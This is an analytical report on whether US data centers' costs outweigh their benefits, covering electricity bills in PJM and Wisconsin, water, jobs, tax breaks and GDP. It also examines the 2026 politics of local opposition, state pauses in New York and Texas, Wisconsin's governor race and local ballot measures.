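Up to 2024, the growth of data centers seems to have slightly lowered average electricity rates in the United States. Since mid-2025, it has added billions of dollars a year to the cost of power in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern US. Data centers use little of the country's water but can strain a small town's supply. They need thousands of people to build them but only hundreds to run them. Nobody seems to have added up all these effects for the whole country, so no single study can confirm or refute the view of the 69% who told Marquette that the costs outweigh the benefits.

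### How a data center changes other people's bills

A utility's fuel costs rise with every megawatt-hour it sells, but its spending on plants and lines is mostly fixed. If it has spare capacity, a big new customer helps pay those fixed costs, and everyone's rate can fall. If it has to build plants or lines to serve the customer, the new fixed costs may exceed what the customer contributes, in which case other customers pay the difference.

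A hypothetical utility sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year. Its plants and lines cost $1 billion a year and its fuel costs $30 per megawatt-hour, so it must charge an average of $130 per megawatt-hour ($1 billion ÷ 10 million + $30). A household that uses 9 megawatt-hours a year pays $1,170. A new data center expects to use 2 million megawatt-hours a year and pay the same rate as everyone else.

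| Case | New fixed costs per year | Data center's actual use | Rate per MWh | Household's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | — | — | $130 | $1,170 |
| Spare capacity, some new lines | $50 million | 2 million MWh | $117.50 | $1,058 |
| New plants and lines | $400 million | 2 million MWh | $146.67 | $1,320 |
| New plants and lines, half the expected use | $400 million | 1 million MWh | $157.27 | $1,415 |

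At the original rate, the data center would contribute $100 per megawatt-hour toward fixed costs, or $200 million a year. The household gains if serving the data center adds less than that and loses if it adds more. Regulators worry most about the last row, where the utility has built for demand that never came. A rule that made the data center pay exactly what it added would keep the household at $1,170 in every case, removing both the risk and the possible saving.

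In PJM, scarcity can raise bills before anyone builds anything. PJM holds auctions for capacity, which is a power plant owner's promise to be available when demand peaks, and it pays every owner the price of the most expensive plant it needs. Suppose buyers need 100 units at $10 each, for a total of $1,000. If data centers raise the need to 104 units and the price to $15, the total becomes $1,560, of which the data centers pay $60. Everyone else pays $1,500 for the same 100 units, and the extra $500 goes to plant owners, including those who have built nothing new.

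### Studies that find lower rates

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities largely fund, compared data center growth with electricity prices across the states from 2015 to 2024. According to EPRI's *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), the largest costs of a power system fall per unit as demand grows. Overall, data centers "modestly reduced" average rates compared with what they would have been otherwise, according to the summary in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Have Data Centers Caused Electricity Rate Increases?* (2026).

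Electricity rates could still go up for other reasons. California's average price rose 40% from 2019 to 2024, mainly because of wildfire costs, although the state added few data centers.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, found in 2025 that electricity prices tended to grow more slowly in states where total electricity demand grew faster. The consultancy E3 points out in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) that PJM was an exception. E3 also cites a Georgia Tech working paper, which found that rates rose slightly on average in a subset of US counties after the first data center arrived. E3 thinks that result needs more research before anyone applies it to today's large clusters of data centers.

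Comparisons between states can mislead because developers look for cheap power, so low prices may have attracted data centers rather than resulted from them. A state's average price also falls when more of its electricity goes to large customers, who pay less per unit than households, even if no customer's rate changes. EPRI at least partly avoided this second problem by separating residential prices from commercial and industrial ones.

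The bigger limitation is that the EPRI data stop in 2024, when many grids still had spare capacity. *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) reports Lawrence Berkeley's newer estimate that data centers use about 4.5% of US electricity and will use between 9.5% and 15% by 2030. They are expected to account for more than 40% of the growth in demand over five years. A utility can serve a few large new customers with its existing equipment, but probably not as many as this growth would bring.

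### What data centers added to costs in PJM

Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets, has estimated what the capacity auctions would have cost without data centers. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) describes their effect as the increase in revenue from including them in the forecast of peak demand.

In the December 2025 auction, data centers accounted for $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion total, Utility Dive reported. About $6.2 billion of that was for data centers not yet built. The next auction also totaled $16.4 billion, and the monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centers accounted for $6.3 billion. Over four auctions, data centers accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46% of all capacity charges. The first three of those auctions cover June 2025 to May 2028, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid’s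 Power Cost* (2026), so none of these charges fall within EPRI's study period.

Utility Dive (2026) reported the monitor's estimate that data centers accounted for $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9%, of PJM's wholesale price this year. If suppliers passed that on evenly, the household in the example above would pay about $94 more a year (9 megawatt-hours × $10.48), or $8 a month. The estimate covers only capacity, not any effect data centers had on transmission or the price of the electricity itself.

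Data centers pay part of the $29.4 billion themselves. The calculation also removes their demand while apparently leaving supply unchanged, but at lower prices some owners might have closed their power plants, which would have pushed prices back up.

Developers can also argue that the shortage has a second cause. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), written for the New Jersey Board of Public Utilities, found that constraints outside the market keep companies from adding power plants as fast as PJM needs them. PJM expects its summer peak to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030. If new plants could connect quickly, the same growth would cost much less. That is a good argument for fixing the process, but households pay the higher price until it is fixed.

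The monitor's figures are probably too low in one respect. PJM had agreed to a maximum price, so once an auction reached it, more demand led to a shortage instead of a higher bill. Utility Dive reported that PJM fell about 210 megawatts short of its reserve target in the auction for 2026-27 and about 6,520 megawatts short in the next one. A smaller reserve raises the risk of blackouts, which the dollar figures don't include.

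EPRI and the monitor can both be right. They studied different years, and EPRI averaged over the whole country while the monitor looked at one grid that was short of supply. At the time of the April 2026 poll, data centers were probably raising electricity bills in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, but their effect elsewhere was much less clear.

Virginia, which is in PJM, has more data centers than any other state. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, concluded that existing rates properly charged data centers for the cost of serving them. But it projected that as the industry grows, a typical household served by the utility Dominion could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, after inflation, for new power plants and transmission.

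### Wisconsin's rate for very large customers

Wisconsin is outside PJM, and its main utilities own power plants, so the main risk to households is having to pay for plants and lines they didn't need. Regulators can reduce this risk by setting a special rate, or tariff, for very large customers.

On April 24, 2026, a week after Marquette finished its national survey, the state's Public Service Commission approved such a rate for We Energies. The terms are in Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Overhauls We Energies’ Data Center Tariff* (2026):

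- The rate applies to customers needing at least 100 megawatts. We Energies had proposed 500.
- Customers must commit for at least 15 years.
- They must pay 100% of the cost of the power plants that serve them.

We Energies had also wanted to offer an option in which a data center would pay for 75% of a new plant. Other customers would have paid the remaining quarter and the fuel costs, in return for the revenue from selling spare power when demand was high. According to Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service, a company executive testified that even this proposal would save those customers $1.5 billion compared with charging data centers the ordinary industrial rate. The comparison is a little generous to the company, since nobody was defending the ordinary rate as the alternative. But it shows why rejecting the application outright would have been a mistake, because the data centers were coming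 anyway and would have paid under rules written for much smaller factories.

Critics wanted households to share in neither the costs nor the revenue. Cassie Steiner of the Sierra Club called this the "safest" arrangement for households, and the commission largely agreed. In the example of the invented utility, it chose to keep the household near $1,170 rather than take a risk to reach $1,058. That seems sensible when a few companies account for most of the new demand and could change their plans.

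Commissioner Marcus Hawkins estimated at the hearing that existing customers would probably pay $63 million by 2027 for transmission that data centers need, and nearly $100 million by 2028. Federal regulators have much of the authority over transmission charges, so the state commission could offer only a partial remedy. We Energies said the decision ensured that no data center costs would be "subsidized by, or shifted to, other customers". That promise was sound for the cost of power plants, but it was too broad because it also covered transmission.

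American Transmission Company, which builds transmission lines and is mostly owned by Wisconsin's utilities, is planning more than $2 billion of projects tied to data centers. In July it proposed a minimum charge for Microsoft's site in Mount Pleasant. We Energies would pay for all the capacity it had requested for Microsoft, even if Microsoft used less, and could pass the charge on to Microsoft (Schulz, 2026, *American Transmission Co., We Energies Seek State Approval for Data Center Costs*). The payments would start when the lines were ready and continue for 15 years after the last line was finished.

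On paper, that would deal with the risk in the table's last row. But Kiefer (2026) reported in August, in *Microsoft challenges ATC plan for data center transmission costs*, that Microsoft and ratepayer advocates had both told federal regulators the plan did not adequately protect Wisconsin residents from the construction bill. The details probably do need work, since the customer meant to pay and advocates for the people the plan is meant to protect made the same complaint.

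In its most recent decision on We Energies' general rates, on November 5, the commission allowed increases of 3.9% in 2027 and 3.5% in 2028, less than the company wanted. A typical household will pay about $7 to $8 more a month in the first year and a further $6 to $7 in the second, according to *Regulators Scale Back Rate Hikes for We Energies, Wisconsin Public Service* (Schulz, 2026). The company again said that none of this was for data centers, but its April application was partly about new generating capacity to support them, so customers could reasonably doubt that claim.

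Still, a typical We Energies household's bill rose 33% between 2022 and 2026, mostly before the state's first hyperscale center opened, so data centers can't be the main reason for the increase. Bills would probably keep rising without them.

Alliant, another Wisconsin utility, negotiated a separate contract for Meta's data center in Beaver Dam. The commission approved it in May after strengthening the charge Meta would owe if it left early. Alliant must also file a standard rate for future data centers instead of negotiating each contract in private, according to Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Ensures Stronger Public Transparency, Customer Protections* (2026). Standard terms make it easier for outsiders to check who is paying, which matters because Alliant initially redacted much of its application.

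### Water on site and at power plants

In its *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centers used about 17 billion gallons of water directly in 2023 and about 211 billion indirectly, through the power plants that supply them. The indirect figure depends heavily on the mix of power plants, since wind and solar farms need almost no water, and on how much reservoir evaporation researchers attribute to hydroelectric dams.

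Data centers directly used 17 billion gallons of water a year, or about 47 million a day. That was about 0.12 percent of the roughly 39 billion gallons that American public water systems withdraw daily. By this measure, water is one of the weaker national arguments against data centers, though it is among the reasons opponents give most often.

A national total is a poor guide to data centers' water use in a particular town. In 2021, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of all the water consumed in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon. Data centers' demand for water also peaks on hot days, when other customers need more too, so a site with modest annual use may still require bigger pumps and mains.

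A data center's water use depends largely on its cooling system. Virginia's auditors found that most data centers in that state used no more water than a large office building, while a few used far more. Microsoft's Mount Pleasant site mostly recirculates its water in a closed loop. In 2025, the city of Racine, which supplies the site, released projections that it would use up to 8.4 million gallons a year, about as much as 75 homes. However, a closed loop often needs more electricity, which can shift some of the water use to a power plant in another town.

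In Wisconsin, fears that data centers will make Lake Michigan run low have little basis. Fears about a rural site that relies on wells could be reasonable, but only a study of the local aquifer would show whether they are.

### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

The Daily Reporter (2026) reported that Meta expected its $1 billion project in Beaver Dam to create 1,000 construction jobs. Roughly 10,000 people helped build Microsoft's first data center in Mount Pleasant. If they worked there for a year on average, construction provided as much work as 550 permanent staff would do in about 18 years (10,000 ÷ 550 ≈ 18). The average may well be shorter, because many trades spend only a few months on a site.

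Virginia has the longest record. Its auditors said a typical 250,000-square-foot data center needs about 1,500 workers at the height of construction and about 50 once it is running. They estimated that the industry supported 74,000 jobs in the state and added $9.1 billion a year to its economy, including the effects on suppliers and on the shops where workers spend their wages. Most of that came from construction, so most of the benefit lasts only as long as companies keep building.

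Estimates like this come from models that trace spending through the economy, and they tend to overstate a project's benefits. They count an electrician's job at a data center as new even if the electrician would otherwise have been building a hospital. Most of the jobs would be additional in a slump, but many would not be in a boom, when the data center may mainly raise electricians' wages and delay the hospital.

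### Tax revenue after tax breaks

Announcements usually give the taxes a data center will pay, but the useful figure is what remains after subtracting exemptions, public spending on the project, and the revenue that would have come in without it.

Virginia's state government gave up $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year by exempting data centers from sales tax. Auditors estimated that the state had recovered about 48 cents in revenue for each dollar it gave up over the previous decade. That is a loss for the state treasury, though not necessarily for Virginians, who also received wages and local tax revenue.

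Data centers supplied between less than 1% and 31% of local revenue in the five Virginia localities with the most mature data center markets. The top figure, which developers like to cite, is for Loudoun County, outside Washington. Loudoun taxes the computers inside the buildings, which are worth far more than the buildings and get replaced every few years. Wisconsin municipalities can tax the land and the buildings but not business computers, so a village there should not expect Loudoun's results.

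Wisconsin municipalities often put a large project in a tax increment district. The extra property tax first pays for roads, pipes and other costs of the development, and the county and the schools get none of it until the district closes. This can be a fair way to finance a water main, but the revenue promised when a project is announced may be many years away.

The value of Wisconsin's 5% sales tax exemption depends on what companies would have done without it. Suppose a company buys $5 billion of exempt equipment for a site with 550 permanent workers. If the company would have gone to another state without the exemption, Wisconsin lost nothing by granting it. If the company would have come anyway, the state gave up $250 million, or about $455,000 per permanent job. Companies have an incentive to say that the exemption was decisive. Most other states with many data centers offer one, so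 a single state that repealed its own might well lose projects. If all of those states repealed theirs, most of the data centers would presumably still be built somewhere.

### What building them adds to the national economy

The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that without investment in data centers and related technology, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1% in the first half of 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*).

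That calculation removes the investment but not the imports that came with it. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, so statisticians add spending on equipment and then subtract imports. When an American company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, investment and imports each rise by $100, leaving GDP unchanged. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that the boom gave an outsized boost to spending in 2025 but contributed less to GDP growth because of these imports.

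Furman's later estimate, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), is much lower. He put the gain so far from building data centers at about 0.3% of GDP, since most of the money goes to imports, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. In an economy of roughly $32 trillion, 0.3% is a little under $100 billion a year, or just under $300 per person. That benefit is real but small enough that most people would never notice it, especially since it isn't shared equally.

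The larger hope is that AI will make workers more productive. Furman calls the evidence so far "debatable and not large". CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reaches a similar conclusion. Output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that adjusts for how hard companies use their workers and machines grew by only 0.07%.

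Neither figure includes every cost and benefit. Many people use AI without paying for it, and GDP mostly misses what those services are worth to them. It also misses noise, lost farmland and any harm AI does to society. If AI makes the economy much more productive in a few years, today's data centers will look cheap. Someone who answered "benefits" in April could reasonably have based that answer on such a forecast.

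### Who gains and who pays

Most of the gains go to shareholders and AI users, few of whom live near any given data center. In PJM, the owners of existing power plants have also profited. The costs fall on neighbors, on electricity customers where capacity is short, and on state taxpayers if the data centers would have been built without the tax breaks.

A project can be good for the country and bad for most people near it. Suppose a data center is worth $20 a year to each of a million people but costs 5,000 neighbors $2,000 a year each in noise, traffic and lower property values. The gains total $20 million a year and the losses $10 million, so the country is better off, but the neighbors are correct when they say the project costs them more than it brings them.

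In the same example, local losses fall on only one person in 200, so if everyone in the country answered for themselves, hardly anyone would say that the costs are greater. Most Americans could be right that data centers leave them personally worse off only if the costs were spread about as widely as the benefits. PJM's capacity charges are spread that widely within its region, but water use, noise and lost farmland are not. Many of the 69% must have been judging something other than their own gains and losses, such as the effect on other people or on society, which these studies do not measure.

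Developers' best argument to a skeptical county is that refusing may save it very little. In September, WisBusiness' *Alliant exec cautions county leaders on rejecting data centers* (2026) quoted Becky Valcq, an Alliant executive and former head of the state's utility commission, urging county leaders to "be careful you understand what you're saying no to". If the data center goes to the next county instead, the grid is just as strained, and the first county has the same electricity prices without the tax revenue or construction work.

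Critics can respond that if a county can't protect its residents' bills by refusing a data center, its consent shouldn't be what protects them either, so the state has to set the terms before anyone builds. Wisconsin's new data center rate is an example of the state setting such terms. Clean Wisconsin's *State regulators make substantial modifications to We Energies' AI data center tariff* (2026) credits the group and other participants with proposing the changes that made We Energies' plan stricter. The company would have accepted weaker terms. Critics can also point out that a town can turn a data center away without losing any of the benefits of AI, since its residents can use the same services from anywhere.

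Developers reasonably answer this last point by saying that if every town reasoned that way, nobody would have the services. The usual solution is for those who gain to compensate those who lose. In the example, paying every neighbor $2,000 a year would use up half of the gains. Property taxes compensate people only roughly, because neighbors just across the municipal boundary may get the noise and traffic but none of the revenue.

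## What voters, local boards and governments did

Opponents of data centers stopped several projects in Wisconsin and won nearly all the local ballot measures on the subject in November 2026. New York's Democratic governor and Texas's Republican governor paused approvals. But only about 5% of Wisconsin voters called data centers their most important issue, and the issue probably did not decide the state's race for governor.

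### Local fights in Wisconsin

| Place | Project | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Caledonia | Microsoft | Microsoft withdrew in October 2025 after local opposition |
| DeForest and Menomonie | One proposal in each | Developers or officials had dropped or shelved both by April 2026 |
| Beaver Dam | Meta | Protest at the announcement in November 2025; under construction by April 2026 |
| Port Washington | Vantage, for Oracle and OpenAI | Under construction; opponents tried to recall the mayor and failed |
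| Wisconsin Rapids | Proposal | Residents demanded a moratorium in August 2026 |
| Janesville | Proposal for the GM/JATCO site | In November 2026, voters gave themselves a say over any project there costing more than $450 million |

Opponents seem to do best before construction starts. In Caledonia, DeForest and Menomonie, the data centers were still only proposals, which a company can abandon cheaply. In Port Washington, even a successful recall of the mayor would not have removed the data center.

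Microsoft's withdrawal from Caledonia also did not mean that it built less in the area, since village planners in nearby Mount Pleasant later backed a larger Microsoft complex. Caledonia residents got what they wanted, but demand on the regional grid may have grown about as much as if Microsoft had stayed.

The planning commission in Wisconsin Rapids, a city of about 19,000 in the center of the state, heard from residents on August 10. Nobody spoke in favor of the data center, Martinez reported, and the audience included people in MAGA shirts and others wearing rainbow pins. Kaitlyn Federwitz, who co-founded the group leading the opposition, asked the city to adopt a moratorium and use the time to write the strictest data center ordinance in Wisconsin.

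A hearing like this shows that some people care a great deal, but not how many. If 5% of the city's adults put data centers ahead of every other issue, that would be about 700 people, enough to fill a large auditorium whatever the other 95% thought.

These seven cases also don't show how often opponents win. Reporters usually hear about a project because people are fighting over it, so a list drawn from the news leaves out projects that a town board approved without a dispute. This makes opposition look more common than it is. The list also leaves out sites that developers never proposed because they expected opposition, so it misses some of the effect opponents have.

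National totals of "blocked" or "delayed" projects have the same weakness. They can also count one data center several times if the developer tried several towns before finding a site. And a company's stated reason for leaving may not be the real one, since a developer that can't get enough electricity might prefer to say it left because residents objected. A better measure would track every proposal in a state, including the uncontested ones, until the company built it or gave up.

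### Would voters ban construction?

In the Marquette Law School Poll's August survey of Wisconsin voters, two-thirds favored a ban on data center construction "for at least a year".

| August 2026 | Costs outweigh benefits | Favor a ban |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | 78% | 67% |
| Republicans | 64% | 53% |
| Independents | 80% | 67% |
| Democrats | 94% | 83% |

The April national survey did not show whether people who thought the costs were greater wanted the government to act. This question helps show that most of them did in Wisconsin. Since 78% called the costs greater and 67% favored a ban, at least 45% must have held both views (78 + 67 − 100). Therefore, between 58% (45 ÷ 78) and 86% (67 ÷ 78) of those who called the costs greater favored a ban.

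Support for a ban was 11 points lower than skepticism in each party, so the partisan gap was 30 points on both questions. Among Democrats, a drop of that size still left an overwhelming majority. Among Republicans it left 53%, with a margin of error of about 8 points, because only half of the sample got the data center questions:

1.96 × √(1.5 × 0.53 × 0.47 ÷ 205) ≈ 0.084

Here 205 is the approximate number of Republicans who answered, and 1.5 adjusts for weighting. Marquette's release correctly describes Republicans as "almost evenly split". WisBusiness' headline, *Poll finds two-thirds of voters favor one-year ban on data center construction* (2026), is also accurate, but it does not mean that both parties want a ban.

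The 67% may also include many people who would accept a weaker measure. Marquette's question offered neither an alternative to a ban nor a "not sure" option. In national polls that offered one or the other, far fewer people chose a ban. Only 23% of voters preferred a moratorium to clear rules in the ARI poll, and 45% were unsure about a national ban when Clark and colleagues asked. A one-year ban may appeal to people because it gives officials time to write rules, which was Federwitz's argument in Wisconsin Rapids.

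### New York's pause

New York was the first state to impose a moratorium. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, put new large data centers on hold for up to a year. The order pauses state environmental permits while officials write rules to protect the environment and electricity customers (King, 2026, *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*).

*Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the legislature had already passed a bill with a one-year moratorium, but Hochul chose to act alone. Majorities in both chambers had therefore voted for a similar measure, so the order reflected more than one politician's reading of the polls.

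The real estate publication Bisnow put the value of the halted development at $10 billion in *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). Some of those projects might never have gone ahead, and others may start a year late, so the state has not necessarily lost that much investment. Hughes and Chayes (2026) reported the next day that business groups had warned the pause could hurt New York.

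If the pause lasts the full year, it will end in July 2027. The rules that follow matter more than the pause itself, because strict ones could keep some developers away for good, while moderate ones could give the industry a clearer path than it had before.

### Texas's pause

Texas followed in August, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility commission and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data center that wanted to connect to the grid, and halted approvals until the audits were complete (Cobler and Martinez, 2026, *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed*). This first order set no fixed end date.

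Texas Governor Abbott's order was a partial moratorium. It could delay about 300 large data centers but did not cover many other projects, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). On September 21, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, called this the latest in a series of escalating steps before the November election.

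Baddour (2026) reported in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* that two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker, had identified 35 permitting actions that Texas regulators took in the weeks after Abbott ordered a moratorium. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality told Foxhall (2026) that it was complying with the order. Both accounts could be true if Abbott's directive left out some kinds of permit.

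Texas's automated permit approval system kept running for a month after Governor Greg Abbott called for a pause, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas has suspended 17 data center construction permits*. The state shut the system down and suspended 17 data center construction permits.

The two pauses are good evidence that politicians in both parties took the opposition seriously. Abbott had particular reason to avoid this conflict, because President Trump strongly supports data centers. But the orders are evidence of what the governors believed about voters, and they may have been wrong.

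The federal government, by contrast, has supported data centers. Trump's 2025 spending bill gave tax breaks to companies that build them, and he kept promoting the projects as public opinion turned against them. A company planning a large center in late 2026 could therefore get federal help but be unable to get a state permit.

### Strong opposition, low priority

In Marquette's August survey, 5% of Wisconsin voters ranked data centers as the most important of ten issues, and another 7% ranked them second. The share ranking them first was also 5% in July (WisPolitics, 2026). Even if all of that 5% were skeptics, only about one skeptic in 16 ranked data centers first (5 ÷ 78).

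In an interview with Martinez, Franklin called it a "real paradox" that so many people opposed data centers but so few treated them as their first or second concern. Franklin said campaigns had bet on the issue, but added, "I remain skeptical that it's the pivotal issue this year."

The figure is less surprising next to the others on the list. Data centers ranked seventh, ahead of abortion policy (4%), public schools (3%) and crime in the respondent's community (1%). The low share for schools doesn't mean that Wisconsin voters don't care about them. Respondents could name only one issue, and 43% named inflation and the cost of living, which left small shares for the other issues.

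The low salience of data centers should weaken opposition much more in a statewide election than at a local hearing. In a race for governor, someone who dislikes data centers may still choose a candidate because of taxes, abortion or party. A planning commission considers one proposal at a time and hears mostly from people who care enough to attend.

### The Crowley-Tiffany race

Tiffany began attacking Crowley over data centers within days of the August 11 primary. A television ad called the Democrat "Data Center David Crowley" and showed him at a candidate forum talking about making Wisconsin an AI and data hub for the country and the world. The narrator warned of farms paved over and lakes running dry.

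The conservative Daily Signal described the ad and the candidates' positions in Bluey's *Data Center Backlash Upends Swing State Governor's Race* (2026):

- Tiffany promised to end state subsidies for data centers, leave the final decision to local communities, protect farmland, make developers absorb the costs and prohibit nondisclosure agreements.
- Crowley also preferred to leave decisions to local leaders and had opposed a statewide moratorium during the primary. He had not ruled out tax incentives, but wanted them tied to measurable returns for the state.

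The candidates differed most on subsidies. They held nearly the same position on whether a town could refuse a data center. Tiffany did not propose a statewide ban either, so voters who wanted one had no obvious candidate.

Tiffany had some reason to think the attack would work. Bluey reported a League of American Workers poll of 1,434 registered voters, taken the same week as Marquette's August survey. It found that 66% had an unfavorable opinion of data centers, including 58% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats. The 12-point partisan gap was much smaller than the 30-point gap in Marquette's survey, probably because the questions differed. Marquette's respondents had to choose a side, and almost all did, while about a fifth of voters in the League's poll had neither a favorable nor an unfavorable opinion.

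Marquette's surveys show little sign that the attack moved many votes. Crowley led among likely voters by 5 points in August, 3 in September and 7 in October, and chance could explain all of these changes. Conway reported that voters in October also thought Crowley would do more than Tiffany on data centers, even though Tiffany's campaign had presented Crowley as the industry's friend for two months. Voters may not have noticed or believed the ads. Because "doing more" is vague, many may also have just named their own party's candidate.

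Democrats' answers were the clearest evidence that the issue was a low priority for voters. In August, 83% of Democrats favored a ban on construction for at least a year. In October, 98% of Democrats who were likely to vote supported Crowley, who had opposed a statewide moratorium. If these likely voters had the same views on a ban as other Democrats, and those views had not changed since August, at least four-fifths of them both favored a ban and backed Crowley. They had other reasons to vote for Crowley, and Tiffany was not offering a ban.

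Crowley won on November 3, and Tiffany conceded that night. With 64.8% of the vote counted, Crowley led Tiffany 54.8% to 45.2%, according to *Crowley beats Tiffany to become first Black governor in Wisconsin history* (Ross, 2026). Republicans had outspent Democrats, spending $123.6 million of the record $195 million that WisPolitics tracked.

Data centers are unlikely to have decided the race, based on a rough calculation. If the issue had persuaded all of the 5% who ranked it first to switch from Tiffany to Crowley, the margin would have moved by 10 points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. That is about the size of Crowley's lead in that partial count. But many of those voters must have been Democrats who would have supported Crowley anyway, and others may have preferred Tiffany's position. If one in ten of the 5% switched, the margin would have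 moved by one point. People who ranked the issue lower could also have switched, but they had less reason to.

Other explanations for Crowley's victory are much stronger. Trump's approval among Wisconsin's registered voters had fallen to 37%, a record low in Marquette's polling there, and Crowley tied Tiffany to the president throughout the campaign. *David Crowley Trumps Tom Tiffany, Wins Gubernatorial Race* (Jannene, 2026) lists Tiffany's main themes as taxes, crime and economic development, and Crowley's as affordability, education, health care and child care. It mentions data centers as one of Tiffany's lines of attack.

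Democrats also did well almost everywhere else. As of November 5, they had gained a net 262 state legislative seats and added members in 54 chambers, while Republicans had gained ground in none (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). When one party gains in so many states at once, it is hard to isolate a cause that was stronger in some places than in others.

Texas shows why it is risky to infer too much from the election results. Republicans lost their state House majority three months after their own governor paused data center approvals. The pause may have come too late to help them, or it may have made no difference, and the seat totals are consistent with both explanations. A better test would compare the shift in votes in towns with a contested data center with the shift in similar towns without one.

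In Wisconsin, Democrats won both legislative chambers and the governor's office. Their voters favor a ban the most, and the party will now be able to pass one, but their governor opposed the idea as a candidate.

### Forty of 41 ballot measures

Local ballot measures are a better test than the race for governor because voters decide on data centers separately from other issues. Even people who never think about the subject see the question on the ballot, so their opinions can still count.

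Bonatesta counted 41 such measures on November 3, and voters took the side of limiting data centers in 40.

| What voters did | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved partial bans | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 | Maine |
| Approved zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin |
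| Approved non-binding statements against data centers | 2 | Illinois |
| Rejected non-binding statements of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rejected rezonings or other steps toward a project | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
| Rejected a review requirement | 1 | North Dakota |

The last row, for Harwood, North Dakota, is the exception. The requirement there would also have applied to other kinds of development, so voters may have rejected it without wanting a data center.

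All but nine of the measures were binding, and 20 imposed a ban or a moratorium. Some of the partial bans were nearly complete, while others covered only large data centers. These votes counter one doubt about Marquette's question on a ban, that people might favor one in a survey but hesitate when it would actually take effect.

Voters approved 27 measures that limited or criticized data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. This mix of wording provides a check that most polls lack, because people who always vote yes or always vote no could not have produced both results.

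Still, the 41 contests were not a representative sample of American towns. More than half were in Ohio, including four rezonings decided by the same voters in the city of Wilmington. Measures tend to reach the ballot where a project is pending or opponents are organized, and towns whose residents are content with their data center have little reason to hold a vote.

Opponents could also win 40 of 41 with a moderate but widespread majority, so the result doesn't mean that opposition is close to unanimous. Suppose local opposition averages 65%, as several national polls found, and varies from town to town with a standard deviation of 8 points, so that about two-thirds of towns fall between 57% and 73%. A town with an even split would then be almost two standard deviations below the average (15 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.9), and about 97% of towns, or 40 out of 41, would have a majority against data centers.

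Ohio and Kansas, which Trump won comfortably in 2024, held 24 of the 41 contests, and the side opposed to data centers won all 24. It could hardly have done so without many Republican votes, even though some of those places may lean Democratic and Democrats had a good year. The vote totals can't show whether most Republicans in each place voted that way.

Ballots don't record voters' reasons either. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, points to electricity costs, local control and the speed of AI construction. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasizes anger over utility bills and pollution, along with years of work by Black environmental organizers.

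Voters had also favored limits in all six local votes held earlier in 2026. In December, Clarksville, Arkansas, was due to hold two referendums on data center bonds, and Mandan, North Dakota, was due to vote on a proposed ban. Opponents' only loss in November was also in North Dakota.
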